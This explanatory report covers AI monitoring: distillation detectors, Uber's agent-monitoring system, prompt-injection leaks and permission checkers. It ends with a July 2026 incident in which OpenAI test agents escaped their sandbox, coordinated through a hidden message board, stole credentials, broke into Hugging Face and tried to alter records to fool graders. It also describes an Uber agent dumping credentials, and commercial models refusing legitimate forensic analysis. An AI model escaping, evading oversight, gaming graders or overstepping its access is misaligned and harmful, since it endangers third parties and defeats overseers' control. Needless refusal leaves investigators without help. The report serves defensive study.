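Academic detectors mostly analyse the queries rather than cards and addresses. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured how far each new query was from the most similar earlier query by the same client, and checked whether these distances followed a bell curve. Artificial queries tended to distort the curve. The method worked against the theft of image classifiers, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that it fails on text. In its original form, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

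Their own detector compares a whole batch of incoming queries, called a window, with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. Software first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then calculates a score called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within past traffic + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

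Suppose pairs of queries from past traffic have an average similarity of 0.30. If the window contains ordinary traffic, the average similarity within the window and the average between the window and past traffic are also about 0.30, so the score is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window contains thousands of variations on one prompt, the average might be 0.60 within the window and 0.25 between the window and past traffic, for a score of 0.60 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40. The provider sets the threshold by comparing batches of past traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

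Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated attacks of four kinds, using windows of 1,500 queries. They adapted several older detectors to the same task:

| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Detected when 5% of queries are the attacker's | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis (distance from the centre of normal traffic) | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
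| SEAT (pairs of similar queries) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| CAP (how widely the queries range) | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis detects more of the most diluted attacks than MMD does, but it also flags about one in seven windows of legitimate traffic. A provider that checked 100,000 such windows a day would get 14,200 false alarms from Mahalanobis and 300 from MMD.

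The steep fall at 5% follows from the formula. If a share *ρ* of the window comes from the attacker, the expected score is *ρ*² times the score for pure attack traffic, so at 5% it is one four-hundredth of that score. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so if the attacker halves their share, the provider needs a window about four times as large. In tests on five of the attacks, the detection rate for the 5% mixture was 1.2% with a window of 100 queries and 74.4% with a window of 1,500.

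Proxy networks mix copying with ordinary requests, which dilutes the signal of copying. Accounts in the February campaigns averaged 670 exchanges each, less than half a window of 1,500. To find diluted traffic, the provider therefore first has to combine queries from several accounts, and combining the wrong ones dilutes the signal further.

An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal traffic. In a test on a model that classifies film reviews, this cut detection of the 5% mixture from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the attacker's copy also fell, from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues tried this on only one attack and expect that stronger methods exist.

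Like the replay monitor, the detector depends on clean records of past traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest sample, the share of honest windows flagged rose to 62.7%, and the detector flagged only 0.3% of windows that also contained 5% attack queries.

The low false-positive rate probably would not hold for a real service. In the tests, honest windows closely resembled the reference sample because they came from the same collections of text. Real customers differ from one another far more. One simulated attack used questions in the style of SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension benchmark. An evaluation firm might send a model the same questions for an honest purpose, and no detector that reads only the queries could tell the firm from an attacker.

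### Real conversations as cover

Since February, Anthropic has attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total. Uren (2026) reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of what it called the largest known attack of this kind. Alibaba included in every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, a repetitive pattern much like those seen in February.

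Other laboratories used prompts that real people had written. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own models and replayed them through Claude. Because these queries are ordinary coding and office work, a detector for narrow or artificial prompts finds little, and the provider has to rely on links between accounts.

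The forwarding also leaked the customers' data. Anthropic found names, company documents and working passwords in the requests, which came from people who believed they were using another company's model.

SenseTime bought some of its material from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Intermediaries had logged their users' exchanges with Claude and sold the transcripts. No monitor on Anthropic's API could detect such a sale, because each query came from someone who wanted the answer and the copying took place on another company's computers.

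Copiers also look for weaknesses in the defences. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Claude returns a reference in place of its raw reasoning, which the API uses to look up that reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, started a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the full text.

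### The October defences and their costs

*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published by Anthropic in October, estimates that new methods had cut the data collected by copiers by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes Anthropic as counting "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the figure refers to reasoning, and copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers in large numbers. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, and its totals from before and after the change would both omit any campaign it never recognised.

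Some of the improvement probably comes from prevention. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts, which should block the trick with the saved reference. Since 31 August, new API accounts have also been unable to edit certain earlier parts of a conversation on compatible models. Copiers had also used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

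Detection relies on a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's February post gave no error rates, but Radar Digital now reports a stated false-positive rate below 0.1% for the company's classifiers. If this rate is per request and errors are independent, a customer who sends 670 legitimate requests has up to a 49% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, a few customers probably receive most of the errors.

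A low overall false-positive rate can therefore hide a high rate among evaluation firms and researchers. Suppose they send 1% of all honest requests, and the classifier blocks 5% of those and no other honest requests. The overall rate would be 0.05%, well within Anthropic's figure, but an evaluator running 10,000 test questions would have 500 blocked. To judge the trade-off, these users would need a separate false-positive rate for requests like theirs.

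Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including some blocked as distillation. The charge makes it more expensive to try thousands of extraction techniques, but honest customers may also have to pay for requests that are wrongly blocked.

Anthropic now bans accounts quickly. It has closed tens of thousands, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. At Alibaba's peak rate, 3,500 accounts would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. But Alibaba would need about 42,000 accounts to keep up that rate for a day if each lasted only two hours. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defences, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

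## Watching AI agents inside a company: Uber's detection system

The accounts that collected Claude's answers belonged to outsiders. A company's data can also leak through an employee's own AI agent, which has permission to read the code, support tickets and databases it needs. The agent may pass on a password or a customer's record by mistake, or because it followed instructions that an attacker planted in something it read.

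The mistakes often start with a small obstacle. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says its auto mode blocked the attempt. The conference slides on *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe an agent at the ride-hailing company Uber that could not log in because a certificate had expired. It dumped credentials, found keys to other development machines and started exploring them, instead of asking the user to log in again.

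Prompt injection can cause a leak even if the user does nothing wrong. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. According to *EchoLeak*, by the Aim Labs researchers who discovered the flaw, one email from an outsider could make Copilot send out anything in its context, such as the chat history or files it had fetched, without the recipient clicking on anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers found the flaw in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

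A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that it could expose emails and files after a single click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft has fixed that one too.

### Why activity logs and text patterns miss these leaks

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records files, processes and network connections on employees' computers. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a support ticket. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other machines, and then contacts a web server. Someone has probably hijacked the agent. If the user had asked it to install software on a remote server, the same two steps could be routine. EDR software would record the same events in both cases, but not the request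 that distinguishes them.

EDR software still catches some leaks. The Uber agent with the expired certificate triggered EDR alerts, because few legitimate tasks involve dumping credentials.

Data-loss prevention tools mostly search for sensitive content, such as text in the format of a card number or an access key. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that this approach is poorly suited to catching a hijacked agent, which may send data over an encrypted connection it is allowed to use. The monitor has to judge whether the agent should have read or sent the data. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) points out that an attacker can also have the agent paraphrase a secret, or leak it a little at a time over a long conversation. At Uber, agents sometimes wrote programs that streamed data out past data-loss prevention tools.

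A leak sometimes leaves no trace on the company's own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in 2025. A malicious email could make the tool search a user's inbox and send out what it found. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an EDR program on the user's laptop could have missed the leak.

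### What Uber's sensor records

Uber built a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) to connect each of an agent's actions to the request that prompted it. Many of the company's agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software and data. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, for instance to search tickets or query a database.

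ADR's sensor is a small program on each employee's computer. Coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save their sessions to files on that computer. Once an hour, the sensor reads those files and rebuilds each session in order. It records the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning, every tool call with its arguments and result, and which MCP servers and software packages the agent could use. Each run takes 0.18 seconds on average.

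Because the sensor runs hourly, a leak may be almost an hour old before the analysis starts. Li and colleagues considered a gateway, which would intercept traffic between the agent, its model and its tools. A gateway would be easier to build, but it would miss much of the context and require changes to the coding tools.

The sensor only covers tools whose files it can read, and an employee can write a short script that calls a model directly, without installing any recognised product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a separate detector for such cases, which combines weak clues from Windows' records of running programs and network connections. ADR's session files are also stored on the same machine as the agent, so an intruder who could edit them might be able to remove the evidence.

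### Two filters and a search for harder attacks

ADR's detector has two stages. In the first, a language model screens every event for warning signs, such as phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving credentials, changes to permissions, or a risky combination of harmless-looking steps. It is instructed to clear only obviously harmless activity and send anything doubtful to the second stage. In the published tests, the first stage used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

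The second stage used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which could look up more information before deciding. It could read a tool's source code to see what it really does, consult a library of known attacks, and check the company's security policies. The model may use all three if an agent writes a file, but may need only a policy check if the agent simply reads one.

A separate system, the Explorer, looks for attacks that the detector might miss. It runs before deployment and uses three AI agents. One creates new attacks by varying and combining known ones, the second runs them in a sandbox, and the third adds the most useful discoveries to the library. The Explorer scores each attack by

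*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*<sup>1.2</sup>

where *ε* is how far the attack got, *σ* how harmless it looked and *τ* how much damage it could do. Doubling the potential damage raises the score 2.3-fold, while doubling either of the other two only doubles it. The highest-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants. The search ends because the designers limit the number of variants. If a fifth of the attacks survive each round and each survivor produces four variants, every round is 20% smaller than the last.

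### Tests on 302 tasks

To test the detector, Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks involving 133 MCP servers. Of these tasks, 42 contain attacks or policy violations, covering 17 techniques, and 260 are harmless. They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. Their version had 38 tasks with attacks and 55 without. They ran three other detectors on the same tasks:

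| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks detected (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks detected (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both benchmarks, but it had an advantage on its own benchmark because its library of known attacks follows the same list of 17 techniques that the researchers used to write the malicious tasks.

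ADR detected 67% of the attacks, but there were only 42, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 79%. It caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions. Those five resemble the leaks described above, in which an agent misuses access it legitimately has.

ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but by the 3/*n* rule, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.15%. If 10 of Uber's 10,000 daily sessions contained a leak and ADR caught two-thirds of them, a rate of 1.15% would produce about 115 false alarms a day, and only about 5% of all alarms would be real. A rate of 0.01% would produce about one false alarm a day, and about 87% of alarms would be real. A test of 260 tasks is too small to tell these two rates apart.

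The 1.2% limit applies only to sessions like the harmless test tasks. The researchers adapted some of these tasks from other benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others. On AgentDojo, ADR wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks (5.5%).

### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the detector one at a time. Without the first stage, it caught 80.5% of the attacks and raised two false alarms. So the first stage, which was meant to let almost no attacks through, had let several through. A rate of 80.5% matches 33 of 41 attacks, which suggests one task was missing from that run.

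The first stage saves a little money. It settled 41% of the tasks on its own and cut the average cost per task from 3.1 cents to 2.4 cents. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would save about $70 a day. If a missed leak costs $25,000, one leak would cancel out almost a year of savings. The saving would probably be larger in production, where a far smaller share of sessions contains an attack.

Saving analysts' time could be a better reason to keep the first stage. Two extra false alarms in 260 tasks would mean about 77 a day at Uber's volume, or 19 hours of work at 15 minutes each. But a difference of two in 260 could easily be due to chance.

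Of the second stage's sources of information, the tools' source code mattered most. Without it, detection fell to 57%, and there were five false alarms, judging by the published scores. Detection fell to 59% without the library of known attacks. The library includes both analysts' entries and the Explorer's discoveries, so this test does not show how much the Explorer alone contributed. Removing the policy check made almost no difference, probably because most of the attacks broke obvious security rules.

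### Ten months at Uber

Uber had run ADR for more than ten months when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. By then it covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 sessions a day. Hu and colleagues later reported over 200,000 sessions a day.

ADR detected hundreds of serious cases in which credentials had left the company's network, and Uber had the owners replace those credentials. Many were long-lived and had gone to AI vendors, model providers or MCP servers. Hu and colleagues say that unintentional leaks are common because agents cannot tell sensitive data from other data.

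Prompt injection was surprisingly rare, probably in part because some models have become harder to hijack. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models, even without auto mode, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its least restricted mode. The attacks had been designed against an earlier Claude model.

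Human reviewers at Uber judged 34% of ADR's alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but not malicious, such as tests by Uber's own security staff. The remaining 49% were false alarms, often from long sessions in which an agent worked through many code files. Li and colleagues argue that many of these were cautious referrals of complicated sessions rather than plain errors, though an analyst still had to read them.

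Those percentages don't measure how many leaks ADR missed. ADR detected two simulated attacks, one from an internal security exercise and one modelled on a published attack through a support ticket, but two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. The benchmark's 67% does not apply to Uber either, because the benchmark's mix of attacks is very different from Uber's.

Uber could estimate the number of missed leaks by having analysts read a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm, but the sample would have to be large. If analysts read 300 such sessions and found no leaks, up to 1% of the unflagged sessions could still contain one, or about 100 a day at 10,000 sessions a day. They would have to read about 30,000 sessions without finding a leak to bring that limit down to one a day.

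### Blocking credentials before they leave

Staff soon had more credential alerts than they could review, and by the time an alert came up, the credential had often left the company. Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches the agent. Cursor and Claude Code both support hooks, small programs that can inspect or block data at set points in a session.

Uber's hook does not use a language model. It looks for text in the format of known credentials and for strings with high entropy, a measure of randomness. If *f* is the share of a string made up by a given character, the usual formula is

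entropy = −Σ *f* log<sub>2</sub> *f*

summed over the different characters. The string "passwordpassword" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character, while 16 different characters have 4. Access keys tend to score high, but so do some harmless strings, such as the codes that identify versions of a file.

Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials (97.2% precision). Fixed patterns work well here because an exposed key is usually a leak whatever the user was trying to do, so the hook can detect it without analysing the request.

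The 97.2% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many credentials the hook missed. A password made of ordinary words or a customer's medical history might not match any pattern. Li and colleagues describe the hook as a check on prompts, so it may also miss a key that the agent finds in a file during a task.

### Checkers that decide before each action

Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run, so it can prevent a leak that ADR would find only afterwards. As reported earlier, it missed 5.7% of simulated data thefts and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. These figures are hard to compare with ADR's, which are measured per task and cover a wider range of attacks. ADR-Bench tasks average 28.5 tool calls. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls and the errors were independent, about 11% of tasks that long would contain at least one wrongful block.

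Another difference is that ADR records the agent's reasoning as evidence of what the agent was trying to do, while Anthropic removes it, along with the results of tool calls, before its classifier makes a decision. The reasoning could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tool results could contain text an attacker planted to mislead it. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier did worse on cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

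In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much of this problem comes from vague requests. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code tasks such as deleting old files, and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. In 132 of them, neither the request nor any tool output had mentioned the limit. A user might ask for the deletion of old test files, for example, without adding that colleagues' files were off limits. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and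 had each product's checker judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. In a separate comparison of nine models, extra information about the files and other targets cut misses from 9% to 1% when the limits were stated, but did not reduce misses overall when they were missing. A monitor like ADR can record every word of a session and still lack the rule it needs, because the user never wrote it down. The tests covered deletions, restarts and cancelled jobs rather than leaks, but a request to "share the results with the team" also leaves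 the limits unstated.

Companies can fill some of these gaps with general rules. After the AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with simulated attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier explicit rules on where confidential data may go. It also had auto mode check whether a code repository is public or private. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A checker can also stop every forbidden request and still be of little use because it blocks most permitted ones. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether checkers could tell permitted requests from forbidden ones when the action itself was identical. Using one small model, they compared two ways of asking it for a decision. Both stopped all 80 forbidden requests, so they would be rated equally on attacks stopped alone, but one let through only ten of the 80 permitted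 requests and the other 71. With the first, the model often gave answers that the software could not read, and the software blocked the action each time.

### The privacy cost of recording sessions

To find out what an agent was asked to do, ADR has to record what employees type. Uber keeps these records for 13 months, which amounts to about 4 million sessions at 10,000 a day, or about 80 million at 200,000 a day. Hu and colleagues found that a significant number of sessions were for personal use, which Uber monitors but does not block by default. The records may therefore contain employees' private information as well as company secrets.

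Uber limits access to security staff, encrypts the data in transit and uses automated scans to remove credentials where possible. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before launch. These measures reduce the risk, but any credential the scans miss stays in the archive, where an intruder could find it together with a description of what it gives access to.

False alarms also intrude on employees' privacy. When about half of the alerts are false, security staff regularly read the sessions of employees whose agents did nothing wrong. The analysis may also spread the data further, since a company that used the same models as the published tests would send its employees' sessions to OpenAI and, in doubtful cases, to Anthropic as well.

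A company could record less. Uber's hook checks prompts before they leave the employee's computer, which does not require a central archive of whole sessions, and auto mode's classifier makes its decisions without the agent's written reasoning. But Li and colleagues did not test ADR without that reasoning, so a company copying the system cannot tell how much detection it would lose by leaving it out.

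## Alarms that did not stop an intrusion: OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Without being told to by any human, they then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Sensors and staff at both companies detected parts of this. OpenAI's August technical report gives exact times for many of the events, so outsiders can compare each alarm with what people did about it.

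In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to attack software that has a security flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, without the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program on an internal server that could reach the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this server and used them to get online. They also left notes for one another on the server, although each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI calls this exchange a message board.

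### OpenAI's alarms by date

| Date (2026) | What staff or sensors noticed | What OpenAI did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it effectively | Missed signal |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | Investigated and let the test continue | Correct signal, misjudged |
| 5 July | An outage of the package server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July | Correct signal without context |
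| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI reports no alarm | Nothing | Missed signal |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Began stopping the tests after five and a half hours | Correct signal, at first without context |

By 26 May, agents were using the package server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access. No better sensor was needed to detect the problem, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. It adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why the observation did not reach the right people.

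On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a search for machines on a network that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before the alarm, and they kept using it until early July.

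The sensor worked and the responders correctly identified the cause, but they misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the test probably made the alarm look normal. A port sweep is suspicious in an accounts department, but an agent taking a hacking test may run one as part of its task. Security staff would call that a benign trigger, like the approved security tests that set off many of the alarms in Illinois.

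In such a test, the target of an action is better evidence of an escape than the type of action. Suppose port sweeps occur in 60% of harmless hacking tests and in 90% of tests where an agent leaves its sandbox. A sweep is then only 1.5 times as likely in an escape, so it is weak evidence of one. If an agent contacts a machine outside its assigned target in 0.1% of harmless tests and in 90% of escapes, that contact is 900 times as likely in an escape. On 27 June the responders had this stronger kind of evidence, since the agents were working their way into the surrounding network.

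The next alarm came after heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the following evening and found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours. They also blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

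Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. They set up a new message board that afternoon. The responders had dealt with a break-in on one server, but the agents had also been sharing methods across separate tests for weeks, and some had trained during that period. The company's responders had found the earlier message board while investigating the alarm of 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know about it. They could have made the connection if they had had a case file listing earlier alarms on the same server.

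OpenAI reports no alarm of its own between 8 and 13 July, when the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face. But its network controls produced possible clues. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and on 9 July the controls blocked another agent's attempt before the agent found a way around them. David C advises treating failed calls as an early sign of an attack, and that advice would apply to these failures. A refused connection is more suspicious when it comes from a machine that has no reason to go online.

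OpenAI also missed a theft on its own network. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its login credentials, and made themselves administrators. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found leftover key material and used it to regain administrator access. An alarm on 13 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have prevented this second break-in.

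### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, or 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. A monitoring tool had detected accounts belonging to the package server making unusual calls to a cloud service to check their own identity or permissions.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
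| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alarm | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete that administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

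So the agents did much of that day's damage after the alarm. An alarm counts equally toward the detection rate whether someone acts on it within minutes or hours later. For an intruder this fast, a monitor's rating also needs to include the time from the alarm until someone stops the activity.

The stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor. In its wider review, the company found that agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use.

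At first, OpenAI did not connect the alarm with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Neither company could have identified the intruder as quickly alone, because each had only part of the evidence.

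In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alarm on 19 July, but by then the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for almost six days, and Hugging Face had already detected and announced it.

A company can't reliably switch off a model unless it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in light use and shut it down.

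This account of the alarms comes mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company helping with the response, validated key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. Their review focused on the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in on OpenAI's own network or the company's investigation process, so it provides no independent check on why staff responded as they did.

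### A weekend inside Hugging Face

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had a language model sorting its security records to separate real signals from "the daily noise", and a correlation of several signals revealed the break-in. Correlation means recognising that separate events, perhaps on different machines, belong to the same intrusion.

The monitor did not get people involved soon enough. Agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. In less than 13 hours over the weekend, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. An analyst who first read the alarm on Monday morning would have been more than a day too late to prevent this escalation.

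The weekend may have caused the delay, though Hugging Face does not say so outright. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. Both details suggest that a serious alarm could previously go unanswered until Monday.

Hugging Face gave a fuller account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two commentaries differ on what it reports about the alarms. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but nobody had connected them, and the alerts' severity was set too low. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the AI system correlated the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

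The summaries differ on whether the correlation worked during the attack, but agree that the escalation failed. The two failures look the same to the person on call, because a correlated signal with a low severity does not wake anyone up, but they have different remedies. Better software could connect more signals, while a failure to page someone calls for a change to the severity scale or the on-call rules.

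### Correlating weak signals

In passages reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's engineers emphasise the volume of activity. They had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Most attempts failed, and the successful ones were hard to find among them. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, similarly writes in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the early probes were each too minor to reach the threshold for escalation.

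A monitor can handle such signals by counting them. Suppose each machine raises an average of *m* weak alarms a day and these alarms occur independently. The chance that one machine raises at least *k* in a day is

P(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> Σ<sub>j<k</sub> *m*<sup>*j*</sup> / *j*!

For *m* = 1 and *k* = 8, this comes to about 1 in 100,000. A company with 1,000 machines would see one false page roughly every 100 days. An intruder who sets off ten weak alarms on one machine in a day would trigger a page, even though no analyst would have read any of those alarms individually.

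Real alarms are not always independent. A faulty software update can set off the same weak alarm on every machine at once. An intruder can also spread out, so that the ten alarms occur on ten different machines. Each machine then has only one or two more alarms than usual, and no machine's count reaches eight.

The monitor then has to group events by something else, such as the credential the intruder used on all ten machines. Anthropic faced the same problem when thousands of accounts were copying Claude. Hugging Face describes an intruder working from many short-lived sandboxes, so counting events by source address would have missed much of the pattern.

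The agents' communications also looked ordinary, because the agents exchanged commands and stolen data through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face. As noze points out, alarms based on a site's reputation do not go off for reputable sites. A cap designed to protect model weights would not have helped either, because the largest private file that OpenAI describes the agents taking was 731 MB, less than a thousandth of a terabyte.

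### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, when they were mostly gathering information, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they broke in, an average of more than five a minute over the day.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions partly from some of the agents' own logs, so their number does not show how many its sensors registered at the time. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, it recovered the logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base and matched them with its own systems' records. The reconstruction would have been less complete without those logs, and a defender cannot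 count on an intruder leaving such records behind.

Hugging Face's records also contained evidence that nobody could read at first, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the data. A filter that looks for text in the format of an access key, like the one Uber uses, would also have missed secrets scrambled this way.

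The investigators used language models to sort the records, and Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. They first lost some time because the commercial models they tried refused to process the attack data. Those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent to another company.

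In the post for SANS, Lee advises security teams to choose and test such a model before they need one. Hugging Face could set up a model quickly because hosting models is its business, but a hospital or a bank might take much longer.

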